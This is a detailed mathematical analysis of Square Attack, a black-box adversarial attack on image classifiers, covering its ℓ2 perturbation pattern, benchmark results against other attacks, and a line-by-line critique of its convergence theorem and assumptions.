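Under an ℓ∞ limit each square has one colour per channel. The ℓ2 pattern is uneven, to imitate the localised perturbations that usually succeed under this limit. It consists of two halves with opposite signs. Each has a peak near its middle and fades towards its edges without reaching zero. For a half with $h_1$ rows and $h_2\le h_1$ columns, the peak sits in row $\lfloor h_1/2\rfloor+1$ and column $\lfloor h_2/2\rfloor+1$, where the brackets mean rounding down. Let $D$ be the distance from the peak, counted in rows or in columns, whichever is larger. With $n=\lfloor h_1/2\rfloor$, Andriushchenko and colleagues give a pixel at distance $D$ the value

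$$\eta^{(h_1,h_2)}(D)=\sum_{j=D+1}^{n+1}\frac{1}{j^2}=\frac{1}{(D+1)^2}+\frac{1}{(D+2)^2}+\dots+\frac{1}{(n+1)^2}.$$

It is a stack of ever larger squares around the same centre, each adding less height than the one inside it. The full pattern puts two such halves side by side and reverses the sign of one:

$$\eta=\left(\eta^{(h,m)},\,-\eta^{(h,h-m)}\right),\qquad m=\lfloor h/2\rfloor .$$

For a window 5 pixels wide, this gives the following grid before scaling.

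```
 0.11   0.11  −0.11  −0.11  −0.11
 0.36   0.36  −0.36  −0.36  −0.36
 0.36   1.36  −0.36  −1.36  −0.36
 0.36   0.36  −0.36  −0.36  −0.36
 0.11   0.11  −0.11  −0.11  −0.11
```

The two peaks hold 67% of the pattern's energy. A pattern 71 pixels wide spreads its energy more, but the nine pixels at each peak, 18 of 5,041 in total, still hold more than a third of it.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested two replacements for $\eta$ on the ResNet-50. The attack averaged 616 queries with the published pattern, 650 with a single-centre pattern, and 1,050 with random signs. The 70% increase with random signs is consistent with the ℓ∞ ablation, where independent signs roughly doubled the average. But random signs lack both the peaks and the smooth areas of $\eta$, so the test doesn't show which of the two matters.

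The evidence for the second centre is much weaker, because adding it saves only 34 queries, or 5%. If the ℓ2 averages vary between seeds by about 3%, as the ℓ∞ average did on this network, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 27 queries, so the saving could easily be chance. The averages may also cover different sets of images, because the ℓ2 attack doesn't succeed on every image. Andriushchenko and colleagues say that the contrast between the halves improved query efficiency, and the averages are consistent with that, but one centre already gives most of the gain over random signs.

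### The tiled start

The ℓ2 attack starts with a 5 by 5 grid of square tiles instead of stripes. It puts the pattern $\eta$ on each tile, with a random sign for each tile and channel, then scales the whole perturbation to size $\epsilon$ and clips the result. In torchattacks, the tiles of a 224-pixel image are 44 pixels wide, which leaves a 2-pixel border unperturbed at the start. With $\epsilon = 5$, pixel values at the peaks change by about 0.18, or 46 brightness steps, while most of the image changes far less.

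Under the ℓ2 limit, the choice of start has only a weak effect on the number of queries, whereas under the ℓ∞ limit, vertical stripes more than halved the median compared with uniform random signs. This is probably because the ℓ2 start is a much weaker perturbation. On a 224-pixel image, the striped start with $\epsilon=0.05$ has an ℓ2 size of about 19, nearly four times the ℓ2 budget of 5. The results on VGG-16-BN fit this explanation. The ℓ∞ stripes alone fool that network on at least half of the images, but the ℓ2 attack needs a median of 109 queries, so its start matters less.

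### Results on ImageNet

The main comparison uses 1,000 ImageNet images, an ℓ2 limit of 5 and at most 10,000 queries. It compares Square Attack with Bandits and SimBA-DCT, the version of SimBA that adds wave patterns instead of changing single pixels. Andriushchenko and colleagues left out SignHunter because it does worse than Bandits on ImageNet under an ℓ2 limit. The last two columns cover only the images on which all three attacks succeed.

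| Network | Attack | Failure rate | Average queries | Median queries | Average, shared images | Median, shared images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Bandits | 9.8% | 1,486 | 660 | 536 | 368 |
| Inception v3 | SimBA-DCT | 35.5% | 651 | 564 | 647 | 552 |
| Inception v3 | Square Attack | 7.1% | 1,100 | 385 | 352 | 181 |
| ResNet-50 | Bandits | 6.8% | 939 | 392 | 635 | 314 |
| ResNet-50 | SimBA-DCT | 12.7% | 582 | 467 | 563 | 446 |
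| ResNet-50 | Square Attack | 0.7% | 616 | 170 | 287 | 116 |
| VGG-16-BN | Bandits | 10.2% | 511 | 196 | 398 | 177 |
| VGG-16-BN | SimBA-DCT | 7.9% | 452 | 360 | 421 | 332 |
| VGG-16-BN | Square Attack | 0.8% | 377 | 109 | 217 | 80 |

Square Attack has the lowest failure rate and the lowest median query count on all three networks. SimBA-DCT has lower average query counts on Inception v3 and the ResNet-50, but those averages exclude its many failures. On the shared images, the better of the two competitors needs at least 1.5 times as many queries as Square Attack on average, and at least twice as many at the median.

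The shared images are the easier ones, so this comparison leaves out many of the harder ones. On Inception v3, SimBA-DCT's failures alone exclude more than a third of the images. The failure rates and averages in the table imply that Square Attack needs between 1,900 and 2,800 queries on average for the images it solves outside the shared set.

Counting each failure as 10,000 queries allows the averages to include all the images. On the ResNet-50, the averages are about 680 queries for Square Attack, 1,560 for Bandits and 1,780 for SimBA-DCT. On VGG-16-BN, they are about 450, 1,480 and 1,210, in the same order. The gap is smallest on Inception v3, where Square Attack averages about 1,730 queries and Bandits about 2,320.

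On the ResNet-50, the ℓ2 version needs 616 queries, compared with 73 for the ℓ∞ version at its usual budget. This difference is weak evidence about the quality of the two updates, because the ℓ2 budget of 5 is a much tighter limit.

### A network that resists gradient attacks

The most striking ℓ2 result is on an MNIST network trained to resist ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked it under an ℓ2 limit instead, comparing Square Attack with projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard white-box attack, which repeatedly moves the image along the gradient and brings it back within the limit. PGD can restart from several random points, and an image counts as broken if any run succeeds. The black-box attacks had 10,000 queries per image. The table shows robust accuracy, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

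| Attack | $\epsilon=2$ | $\epsilon=2.5$ | $\epsilon=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1 run | 79.6% | 69.2% | 57.6% |
| PGD, 10 restarts | 67.4% | 51.3% | 29.8% |
| PGD, 100 restarts | 59.8% | 36.0% | 12.7% |
| SignHunter | 95.9% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| Bandits | 80.1% | 32.4% | 12.5% |
| SimBA, pixel by pixel | 87.6% | 75.8% | 58.1% |
| Square Attack, 1 run | 16.7% | 2.4% | 0.6% |

At a budget of 2, the network still appears almost 60% robust after 100 restarts of PGD, which has full access to it, but a single run of Square Attack lowers the figure to 16.7%. Measured robustness falls steadily as PGD goes from 1 to 100 restarts, which suggests that the gradients are misleading, because a gradient attack that works well should gain little from new starting points. Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute PGD's failure to gradient masking, which earlier work had found in this network.

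SignHunter's result shows the weakness of spreading an attack's budget evenly. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so at a budget of 2 each one changes by $2/\sqrt{784}\approx0.071$. The network's training covered changes four times as large on every pixel at once, so such an attack searches only among perturbations that the network was trained to resist. Even at a budget of 3, it changes each pixel by only 0.107.

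A localised attack can go well beyond the trained range. With a budget of 2, for example, it can turn four pixels from black to white. Square Attack probably succeeds here largely because it can concentrate its changes in small areas.

The rule for unused energy in step 2 may help too. Most of an MNIST image is black, and clipping removes the darkening half of any pattern placed there, which is about half of its energy. The rule puts this lost energy into the next window the attack fills. Without it, the attack would run at roughly 70% of its allowed size.

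SimBA's steps differ from Square Attack's in more than size, so its 87.6% alone doesn't show that squares work better than single pixels. SimBA tries each pixel once, using at most two queries to test a lighter and a darker value. It cannot undo a step, so it can't recover budget used early on a poor pixel, whereas Square Attack can remove the perturbation from a window and use that budget elsewhere.

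If SimBA never returns to a pixel, it can use at most 1,568 of its 10,000 queries on a 784-pixel image. Its step length is also fixed, so it cannot change a pixel more when that pixel turns out to matter. A fair test of the effect of window shape would run Square Attack's own budget-moving scheme with single-pixel windows, but the MNIST comparison does not include this test.

Bandits does badly at a budget of 2, but at 2.5 and 3 it does slightly better than PGD with 100 restarts. An attack that estimates gradients from scores can thus sometimes overcome this network's masking if the budget is large enough.

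### Reaching a chosen wrong class

The ℓ2 attack is much weaker when the attacker wants the model to predict one particular wrong class. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that it fails on 33.5% of the images in this targeted setting, compared with at most 7.1% for untargeted attacks on ImageNet. They claim an advantage over earlier attacks "especially in the untargeted setting".

A targeted attack has to raise one class's score above all the others, and that class may have started with a very low score. This usually takes a larger change to the image, and an ℓ2 budget of 5 leaves little room for one. The update may also suit targeted attacks badly, because they need many small corrections and each ℓ2 proposal has to reduce the change elsewhere in the image to make one. The 33.5% figure isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. The result matters little for testing defences, because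 robust accuracy counts an image as lost whichever wrong class the network picks.

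## The convergence theorem and its proof

The evidence for Square Attack's design so far comes from experiments. Andriushchenko and colleagues also prove a theorem about the search loop, Proposition 2, which applies to random search with any update that meets certain conditions. It bounds how steep the loss can still be after a given number of queries.

### The premises

Let $g$ be the loss as a function of the $d$ pixel values, $x_t$ the image after $t$ steps and $\delta_t$ the random update at step $t$. The search moves to $x_t+\delta_t$ if the loss is lower there, and otherwise stays at $x_t$. The overlap $\langle\delta,v\rangle$ of an update $\delta$ with a direction $v$ is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and is zero when the two are perpendicular.

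The loss must be $L$-smooth on the whole space $\mathbb{R}^d$, which means that for any two points $x$ and $y$

$$\|\nabla g(x)-\nabla g(y)\|_2\le L\,\|x-y\|_2 .$$

The updates must meet three conditions, where $\gamma_t$ is the step size, $C$ and $\tilde C$ are positive constants, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the random draws:

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta_t]=0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\|\delta_t\|_2^2\le C\gamma_t^2,\qquad \mathbb{E}|\langle\delta_t,v\rangle|\ge\tilde C\gamma_t\|v\|_2\ \text{ for every } v .$$

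Smoothness rules out kinks and cliffs, where the slope at one point can't be used to predict the loss a short distance away. Andriushchenko and colleagues give networks with softplus, swish or ELU activations (smooth versions of the non-linear step between layers) as examples that qualify. "On the whole space" means that the search may step anywhere, with no perturbation budget and no clipping. Andriushchenko and colleagues omit these limits because constrained problems of this kind are much harder to analyse.

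The mean-zero condition rules out updates that favour one direction. For example, if a loss has a single variable and increases with it, an update that always adds 1 to the variable meets the other two conditions, but the search rejects every proposal and never moves.

The limit on squared length rules out steps that are too long on average for their step size. Long steps are a problem because the proof uses the slope at a step's starting point to estimate the step's effect, and this estimate becomes less accurate as the step gets longer.

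The overlap condition excludes update distributions that have zero overlap with some nonzero gradient. For example, if every update changes only the green channel, the overlap is always zero at an image where only the red values affect the loss. The search then has no slope to follow, however steep the loss is in red. Square Attack's one-colour update can also have zero overlap with a nonzero gradient, so Andriushchenko and colleagues apply the theorem to the independent-sign update.

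Under these premises, and with a step size of $\gamma_t=\gamma/\sqrt T$ for some constant $\gamma$, Proposition 2 states that

$$\min_{t=0,\dots,T}\mathbb{E}\|\nabla g(x_t)\|_2\le\frac{2}{\gamma\tilde C\sqrt T}\left(g(x_0)-\mathbb{E}\,g(x_{T+1})+\frac{\gamma^2CL}{2}\right).$$

### The proof, line by line

Smoothness limits how far the loss can stray from a straight-line prediction. Along the way from $x_t$ to $x_t+\delta_t$, the gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance covered, and adding up these changes gives

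$$g(x_t+\delta_t)\le g(x_t)+\underbrace{\langle\nabla g(x_t),\delta_t\rangle}_{a}+\underbrace{\tfrac L2\|\delta_t\|_2^2}_{b}.$$

The term $a$ is the change that the slope predicts, and $b$ is the most that curvature can add to it.

The search keeps the lower of the old and the new loss. The loss after the step is therefore at most

$$g(x_{t+1})\le g(x_t)+\min\{0,\,a+b\}.$$

A minimum is awkward to average, so the proof rewrites it with the identity $2\min(p,q)=p+q-|p-q|$. Setting $p=0$ and $q=a+b$ gives

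$$\min\{0,\,a+b\}=\tfrac12a+\tfrac12b-\tfrac12|a+b| .$$

The triangle inequality in the form $|a+b|\ge|a|-|b|$ then separates the slope from the curvature. Since $b$ is never negative,

$$g(x_{t+1})\le g(x_t)+\tfrac12a-\tfrac12|a|+b .$$

The next step is to average over the draw of $\delta_t$, with the current image $x_t$ held fixed. The term $\frac12a$ disappears, because the average of $\langle\nabla g(x_t),\delta_t\rangle$ is the overlap of the gradient with the average update, which is zero. The overlap condition, with the gradient as the direction $v$, makes the average of $|a|$ at least $\tilde C\gamma_t\|\nabla g(x_t)\|_2$. The limit on squared length keeps the average of $b$ at or below $LC\gamma_t^2/2$. Averaging over the images $x_t$ that the search may have reached gives

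$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[g(x_t)-g(x_{t+1})\bigr]\ge\frac{\gamma_t}{2}\Bigl(\tilde C\,\mathbb{E}\|\nabla g(x_t)\|_2-LC\gamma_t\Bigr).$$

A steep gradient thus forces the loss to fall, and since the total fall is limited, the gradient can't stay steep for long. To make this precise, solve for the gradient and add up the inequalities for $t=0,\dots,T$ with the same step size $\gamma_t=s$ throughout. Every loss between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so all of them cancel:

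$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\mathbb{E}\|\nabla g(x_t)\|_2\le\frac{2}{\tilde Cs}\left(g(x_0)-\mathbb{E}\,g(x_{T+1})+(T+1)\frac{LCs^2}{2}\right).$$

The smallest of $T+1$ numbers is at most their average, so dividing by $T+1$ bounds the smallest expected gradient. Substituting $s=\gamma/\sqrt T$ gives the proposition. The published proof makes a small error by dividing the $T+1$ terms by $T$ and counting the curvature term only $T$ times. Dividing by $T+1$ fixes this, and the stated bound holds.

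Over $T$ steps of size $s$, the curvature terms add up to something proportional to $Ts^2$. This sum is large when the steps are long, but short steps each make little progress. A step size of order $1/\sqrt T$ balances the two by keeping the sum constant however long the search runs.

### Why discarding bad proposals is enough

A random update is as likely to point uphill as downhill, so a search that kept every proposal would make no progress on average. Suppose the slope contributes $+0.3$ or $-0.3$ to the change in loss with equal probability, and curvature adds 0.1 in both cases. The loss then rises by 0.4 or falls by 0.2, so keeping every proposal raises it by 0.1 per step on average. If the search rejects proposals that raise the loss, the loss falls by 0.2 half the time and stays the same otherwise, an average drop of 0.1 per step.

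The search doesn't require the downhill direction in advance, because comparing the losses before and after a step shows whether the step lowered the loss. But for either proposal to lower the loss, the slope has to outweigh the curvature. If the slope contributes only $\pm0.05$ and the curvature adds 0.1, both proposals raise the loss and the search stays where it is. Halving the step halves the slope term and quarters the curvature term, so short enough steps always make progress wherever the gradient isn't zero.

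The proof understates this progress. In the example, it guarantees a fall of only $0.15-0.1=0.05$ per step, because its use of the triangle inequality adds the curvature term even for discarded proposals, which leave the loss unchanged. A tighter bound is possible if $\delta$ and $-\delta$ are equally likely, as they are with random signs. In each such pair, one proposal changes the loss by at most zero and the other by at most $b-|a|$, so the average change is at most $\frac12(b-|a|)$. In the example, this bound equals the true value of $-0.1$. It halves both the published proof's curvature term and the number of queries derived from it.

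### What the theorem guarantees

The smallest expected gradient norm falls like $1/\sqrt T$, so a gradient ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many queries. The smallest norm can occur at any image the search passes through, not necessarily the last. The attacker can't identify that image, because they see only the model's scores and not its gradients. But the loss never rises during the search, so the final image has a loss at least as low as the image with the smallest gradient.

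The gradient tends to zero only if the loss has a lower bound, a condition that Proposition 2 leaves implicit. On a loss that decreases forever at a constant rate, the search keeps descending and the gradient never shrinks. The inequality still holds, because the expected decrease $g(x_0)-\mathbb{E}\,g(x_{T+1})$ on its right-hand side keeps growing.

A point with zero gradient, called a critical or stationary point, need not be a minimum. *Convex Until Proven Guilty* (2017) notes that saddle points and local maxima are stationary too, but that methods that only go downhill end at a local minimum except in pathological cases. A general theorem can't realistically guarantee reaching the global minimum. *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I* (2017) cites a classical result that, in the worst case, the work needed to get close to it grows exponentially with the number of variables, even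 for methods with access to all the derivatives.

The attacker, however, wants a negative margin, and a vanishing gradient is neither necessary nor sufficient for that. The search may settle in a local minimum where the margin is still 0.4 and the classifier still predicts "cat". The margin may also fall below zero while the gradient is still large, and then the attack stops.

The theorem is least informative for networks that mask their gradients, which is where Square Attack is most useful. The loss of such a network can be nearly flat around the original image, in which case the theorem's conclusion already holds at $t=0$, before the search begins. A search with large steps may still leave this flat region, but the proof derives all progress from the slope at the current image and so gives no reason to expect this.

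### How many queries it takes

Let $\Delta$ be the total fall in loss, or an upper limit on it, and let $\tau$ be the gradient norm to reach. The bound is then proportional to $\Delta/\gamma+\gamma CL/2$, which is smallest at

$$\gamma=\sqrt{\frac{2\Delta}{CL}}.$$

With this value the bound becomes $2\sqrt{2CL\Delta}\,/(\tilde C\sqrt T)$. Setting it equal to $\tau$ and solving for $T$ gives

$$T=\frac{8C}{\tilde C^2}\cdot\frac{L\Delta}{\tau^2}.$$

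An attacker knows neither $L$ nor $\Delta$, so they would have to guess $\gamma$. A guess that is off by a factor of 2 in either direction raises the number of queries by 56%, and one that is off by a factor of 10 multiplies it by about 25.

For the independent-sign update with $c$ channels and squares of side $h$ on an image $w$ pixels wide, Andriushchenko and colleagues calculate

$$\mathbb{E}\|\delta\|_2^2=4c\epsilon^2h^2,\qquad \mathbb{E}|\langle\delta,v\rangle|\ge\frac{\sqrt2\,\epsilon h^2}{w^2}\,\|v\|_2 .$$

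Here $\epsilon$ plays the part of the step size $\gamma_t$, so $C=4ch^2$ and $\tilde C=\sqrt2\,h^2/w^2$. The theorem therefore needs $\epsilon$ to shrink as $T$ grows, while the attack keeps it fixed. Inserting the constants gives

$$T=\frac{16\,c\,w^4}{h^2}\cdot\frac{L\Delta}{\tau^2}.$$

When the square covers the whole image, $h=w$ and the first factor is $16cw^2=16d$, so the number of queries is proportional to the number of pixel values. Smaller squares need more queries. The table lists the factor that multiplies $L\Delta/\tau^2$ for a colour image 224 pixels wide.

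| Side of the square | Factor in the bound |
|---|---|
| 224 (whole image) | 2.4 million |
| 50 | 48 million |
| 18 | 373 million |
| 3 | 13.4 billion |

The remaining quantity $L\Delta/\tau^2$ is at least 2 even when the aim is only to halve the initial gradient, if $\Delta$ is the distance from the initial loss to its lower limit. A single step along a gradient of length $G$ can lower an $L$-smooth loss by $G^2/(2L)$, so $\Delta$ is at least that large. For squares 50 pixels wide, the theorem guarantees a halved gradient only after some 97 million queries. The complete attack fools the ResNet-50 after 73 queries on average, so the bound can't explain why it is fast.

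The factor $w^4/h^2$ comes from the worst possible gradient, one confined to a single pixel. A random square covers that pixel with probability $h^2/w^2$ and otherwise has no overlap with the gradient. If every square instead contained its proportional share of the squared gradient, $h/w$ would replace $h^2/w^2$ in the calculation, and the factor would be $16d$ for every side length. The gradients of real networks lie between these extremes.

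The theorem therefore gives no reason to use small squares, since they are a disadvantage in its worst case and make no difference in its best case.

Within this theorem, no other update could improve on the $16d$ for random signs over the whole image by more than a factor of two. The squared length of an update is the sum of its squared overlaps with the $d$ coordinate directions, and by the overlap condition each squared overlap averages at least $\tilde C^2\gamma_t^2$. So $C$ is at least $d\tilde C^2$, and the theorem can never give fewer than $8d\,L\Delta/\tau^2$ queries.

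### Other gradient-free guarantees

The bound on the number of steps for gradient descent has the same dependence on $\tau$ as the bound for random search, but without the factor $d$. Each step lowers the loss by at least $\tau^2/(2L)$ as long as the gradient is longer than $\tau$, so $2L\Delta/\tau^2$ steps are enough. According to *On the complexity of finding stationary points of smooth functions in one dimension* (2022), no method that uses gradients has a better worst-case rate in high dimensions.

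Nesterov (2011), in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*, found the same slowdown for methods that estimate a slope from two function values. They usually need at most $n$ times as many iterations as gradient methods, where $n$ is the number of variables. His method estimates the gradient from a single random direction and steps along that estimate. The estimate is close to the true gradient on average, but its mean squared length is up to $n+4$ times that of the true gradient, so the steps must be about $n$ times shorter. Most of his bounds are for convex functions, which have no misleading local minima, though he also treats convergence to stationary points of nonconvex functions. Andriushchenko and colleagues compare their rate to that of the journal version, which Nesterov wrote with Spokoiny (2017).

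Nesterov also mentions plain random search, which Proposition 2 covers, as an old idea criticized for its numerical performance. However, random search's worst-case guarantee is of the same order as that of his own method.

Proposition 2 most closely resembles a result in *Stochastic Three Points Method for Unconstrained Smooth Minimization* (Bergou, Gorbunov and Richtárik, 2019). Their method draws a random direction, evaluates the loss one step forwards and one step backwards along it, and moves to the best of these two points and the current one. Their proof also starts from the smoothness bound and uses nearly the same conditions on squared length and overlap, but it doesn't need the mean-zero condition because testing both signs removes any preference for one direction. Bergou and colleagues do state that the function must have a lower limit.

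Trying both signs doubles the progress and the queries per step. The table compares the guarantees for random signs over the whole image, in multiples of $L\Delta/\tau^2$.

| Method | Steps | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 2 | 2 gradients |
| Random search, as in Proposition 2 | $16d$ | $16d$ losses |
| Random search, with the closer count above | $8d$ | $8d$ losses |
| Stochastic three points | $4d$ | $8d$ losses |

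The factor of two between Proposition 2 and the three points method therefore comes from the triangle inequality and doesn't reflect a real difference in efficiency.

Bergou and colleagues run into the same problem as with small squares when updates change one variable at a time. Their bound for these updates grows like $n^2/\tau^2$, but it limits the sum of the absolute slopes instead of the gradient's ordinary length. When the gradient is spread evenly over the variables, as in the calculation for squares, that sum reaches its maximum of $\sqrt n$ times the length, and the bound falls back to order $n/\tau^2$.

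Like Proposition 2, their theorem concerns the best point of a run and an average over runs, so it leaves open how a single run behaves. *On the Almost Sure Convergence of the Stochastic Three Points Algorithm* (2025) proves that, with probability 1, the smallest gradient so far in a run of the three points method tends to zero at a rate arbitrarily close to $1/\sqrt T$.

A better search method could not remove the factor $d$ in general. *On Global Joint Lower Bounds in Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Optimization* (Xia and Yuan, 2026) proves that any method that uses only exact function values, even a randomised one, needs on the order of $d\,L\Delta/\tau^2$ evaluations for some smooth functions. The result holds when the dimension is large compared with $L\Delta/\tau^2$ and the function's steepness does not limit the fall $\Delta$ too tightly. The proof constructs functions in which the way down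 follows a long series of hidden directions, and the method must spend evaluations finding each one separately. An attack that succeeds within a few dozen queries on an image with 150,528 pixel values must therefore benefit from properties of image classifiers that Proposition 2 does not assume.

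## How far the theorem covers the attack as it is run

Proposition 2 applies to any update that has mean zero, bounded squared length and a minimum overlap with every direction. Square Attack's update, a square with one sign per channel, fails the overlap condition. Andriushchenko and colleagues say so right after the theorem, and show that a square with independent signs meets it. The theorem also assumes an unconstrained search, a smooth loss and steps that shrink as the query limit grows. The attack departs from all three assumptions, even with independent signs.

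### Where the one-colour update fails

A single direction breaks the overlap condition if every possible update has zero overlap with it.

The supplement by Andriushchenko and colleagues gives such a direction for squares 2 pixels wide, but the printed formula is wrong. It sets the entry in row $k$ and column $l$ to $(-1)^{kl}$ in every channel. The product $kl$ is odd only when both $k$ and $l$ are odd, so every 2 by 2 window contains one −1 and three +1s, which add up to 2. The supplement instead gives the sum as $-1+1-1+1=0$. The checkerboard signs $(-1)^{k+l}$ do add up to zero, and Andriushchenko and colleagues probably meant these.

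```
(−1)^(kl)        (−1)^(k+l)

− + − +          + − + −
+ + + +          − + − +
− + − +          + − + −
+ + + +          − + − +
```

The slip does not affect the conclusion. But with the signs as printed, a one-colour update on a colour image has an overlap of $4\epsilon$ times the sum of three random signs. This overlap is never zero, so the printed direction is not a counterexample.

The checkerboard only defeats even side lengths. In a window with an odd side, one sign outnumbers the other by one, and five of the nine side lengths in the ImageNet schedule are odd. A wave that repeats every $h$ columns works for any $h$ of 2 or more:

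$$v_{k,l}=\cos\frac{2\pi l}{h}.$$

Any $h$ neighbouring columns contain exactly one full period, whose values add up to zero. For $h=3$ they are −0.5, −0.5 and 1. No such wave exists for $h=1$, because a single nonzero value cannot add up to zero. The condition still holds at $h=1$, because the one-colour and independent-sign updates are then the same, with one sign per channel for one pixel. Square Attack reaches that size late in a CIFAR-10 run but never on ImageNet, where the squares stop shrinking at 3 pixels.

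The theorem's conclusion fails here too. If the loss is a linear function of the image, with slopes that form the wave, an unclipped one-colour square does not change the loss, so the search rejects every proposal and the gradient never shrinks.

The single pattern $\cos(2\pi k/3)\cos(2\pi l/5)$ has zero overlap with any square whose side is a multiple of 3 or 5. That covers seven of the nine sizes on ImageNet, all except 13 and 4. On a linear loss with this pattern as its slopes, the unclipped search would accept no squares in its first 1,000 queries.

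The gradient of a real classifier will hardly ever match such a wave exactly, and the proof uses the overlap condition only at the images the search visits. If the gradients at those images always had some minimum overlap with one-colour squares, the theorem would cover those squares as well. Nobody seems to have measured whether the gradients do.

Clipping also means the attack as run can make progress on a loss that leaves the theorem's version of the one-colour search stuck. One example, for a greyscale image and squares 2 pixels wide, is a linear loss whose slope alternates between +1 and −1 from column to column. If two neighbouring columns currently carry $+\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$, they add $2\epsilon$ to the loss in each row. Repainting both in either colour brings that contribution to zero, so the loss falls by $4\epsilon$ over the square's two rows and the attack accepts the square.

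### Why independent signs meet the conditions

When the signs are independent, each of the $ch^2$ pixel values in the square changes by $+2\epsilon$ or $-2\epsilon$ with equal probability. The average update is therefore zero, and the squared length is always $ch^2\cdot(2\epsilon)^2=4c\epsilon^2h^2$. Only the overlap is harder to handle, and for it the proof uses two standard inequalities, one for the signs and one for the position of the square.

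Hold the square in place, and let $V$ be the part of the direction $v$ that lies inside it. The overlap is then $2\epsilon$ times a sum of the entries of $V$ with random signs. Khintchine's inequality limits how far such a sum can cancel on average. For any fixed numbers $a_j$ and independent random signs $s_j$,

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl|\sum_j s_ja_j\Bigr|\ \ge\ \frac1{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2}.$$

The worst case is two equal numbers. With $a_1=a_2=1$, the sum is 2, 0, 0 or −2, so its average absolute value is 1, while the square root on the right-hand side is $\sqrt2$. For the square, the inequality implies that the average overlap is at least $\sqrt2\,\epsilon\,\|V\|_2$.

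The position still varies, and Jensen's inequality takes care of that. For lengths, it says that the average length of several vectors is at least the length of their average. A walk of 3 km east and one of 4 km north have an average length of 3.5 km, while their average, 1.5 km east and 2 km north, is only 2.5 km long. To use this, fill the rest of the image with zeros around $V$, so that every position of the square gives a vector of full size. If each pixel lies inside the square for $h^2$ of $w^2$ equally likely positions, the average of these vectors is $(h^2/w^2)\,v$. Altogether,

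$$\mathbb{E}|\langle\delta,v\rangle|\ \ge\ \sqrt2\,\epsilon\;\mathbb{E}\|V\|_2\ \ge\ \frac{\sqrt2\,\epsilon h^2}{w^2}\,\|v\|_2 .$$

How loose the bound is depends on the direction of $v$. If all of $v$ sits in one pixel value, the square hits it with probability $h^2/w^2$, and the overlap is then exactly $2\epsilon\|v\|_2$ in size. The average overlap is only $\sqrt2$ times the bound in this case, and that factor comes from the worst case of Khintchine's inequality. If all entries of $v$ are equally large, every square covers the same share of them, and the average overlap is about $1.6\,\epsilon\,(h/w)\,\|v\|_2$, whatever the signs of the entries. The table lists the average overlap for a colour image 224 pixels wide, divided by $\epsilon\|v\|_2$.

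| Side of the square | Proved minimum | Gradient in one pixel value | Gradient spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 1.60 |
| 50 | 0.070 | 0.100 | 0.36 |
| 18 | 0.0091 | 0.013 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.00025 | 0.00036 | 0.022 |

For 3-pixel squares, the bound is about 85 times too low if the gradient covers the whole image evenly.

The proof lets squares wrap around, so that a square running off the right edge continues on the left. Andriushchenko and colleagues assume this to avoid edge effects, but the attack itself doesn't wrap squares. Without wrapping, only one of the $175^2=30{,}625$ positions of a 50-pixel square covers a given corner pixel, compared with about one in twenty under wrapping. The overlap condition still holds, but with a constant roughly 1,500 times smaller. The query count in the theorem grows with the inverse square of that constant, so it becomes more than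 two million times larger.

In the published code, the squares never reach the last row or column of the image, so a gradient that is nonzero only there overlaps none of them. The condition therefore fails for independent signs as well. Adding the one missing offset in each direction would fix this.

### What clipping does to the search

Proposition 2 applies to a search with no limit on the size of the perturbation. In that search, three accepted squares that each lighten the same pixel by $2\epsilon$ would raise its value by $6\epsilon$, or 0.3 when $\epsilon = 0.05$. The attack clips the perturbation at $+\epsilon$, which changes the average update.

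If a pixel value was 0.40 in the original image and is now 0.45, a lighter square leaves it at 0.45 and a darker one moves it to 0.35, so the average change is −0.05. A value at 0.35 moves up by 0.05 on average, so in both cases the average value after a repaint is the original 0.40. If $\nu$ is the current perturbation and the square covers each pixel with probability $q$, the clipped update has mean $-q\nu$ instead of zero.

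The proof needs a zero mean to remove the term $\frac12a$, half the change that the slope predicts. With clipping, the average of this term is

$$-\frac q2\,\langle\nabla g(x_t),\nu\rangle .$$

The overlap between the perturbation and the gradient is probably small early in the attack, because random stripes have little to do with the gradient. Once the search has made progress, the perturbation mostly points in a direction that lowers the loss. The overlap is then negative, which makes the term positive, so the average proposal raises the loss.

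A better proof could not extend the theorem's conclusion to the clipped search, because the gradient need not become small there. Suppose the loss is the pixel value from the example, so that its slope is 1 everywhere. The clipped search lowers the value to 0.35, the lowest the budget allows, and stays there, but the gradient is still 1. A theorem for a search with a limit on the change would have to show instead that no allowed direction lowers the loss.

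A weak guarantee holds for the clipped ℓ∞ attack with one-colour squares, and it needs neither smoothness nor any overlap. The search moves among the finitely many corners of the allowed box and accepts a new corner only if the margin loss is strictly lower there. It therefore never returns to a corner it has left, and it accepts only finitely many squares. If the attack ran forever at its final square size, it would keep drawing every possible square and colour. With probability 1, it would eventually reach either an adversarial example or a corner where repainting any single square of that size does not lower the loss.

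This does not bound how long the search takes to get stuck, and the box can have $2^{150{,}528}$ corners for a 224×224 image. The classifier may also still be right at the corner where the search gets stuck. On CIFAR-10, where the squares shrink to one pixel, the search is stuck when recolouring any single pixel doesn't help, although recolouring two together might.

### Kinks in the loss

A loss is smooth in the theorem's sense only if its slope never jumps. The margin loss is not smooth because it contains a maximum over the scores of the wrong classes. For an image of a cat, when "dog" overtakes "fox" as the highest-scoring wrong class, the slope of the margin jumps from that of the cat-fox score difference to that of the cat-dog difference. The margin has these jumps even if the network is made entirely of smooth functions.

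The proof survives them, though. The margin is also the smallest of the score differences:

$$g(x)=\min_{k\neq y}\bigl(s_y(x)-s_k(x)\bigr).$$

The theorem extends to the margin loss of any network with smooth scores. The margin is the smallest difference between the score of the true class, say "cat", and the score of any other class. Suppose each of these differences is $L$-smooth. The proof uses smoothness only to bound the loss from above after a step. If "fox" is the closest rival before the step, the new margin is at most the new difference between "cat" and "fox", which smoothness bounds using its slope and a curvature term. The rest of the proof holds with the slope of "cat minus fox" in place of the gradient of $g$.

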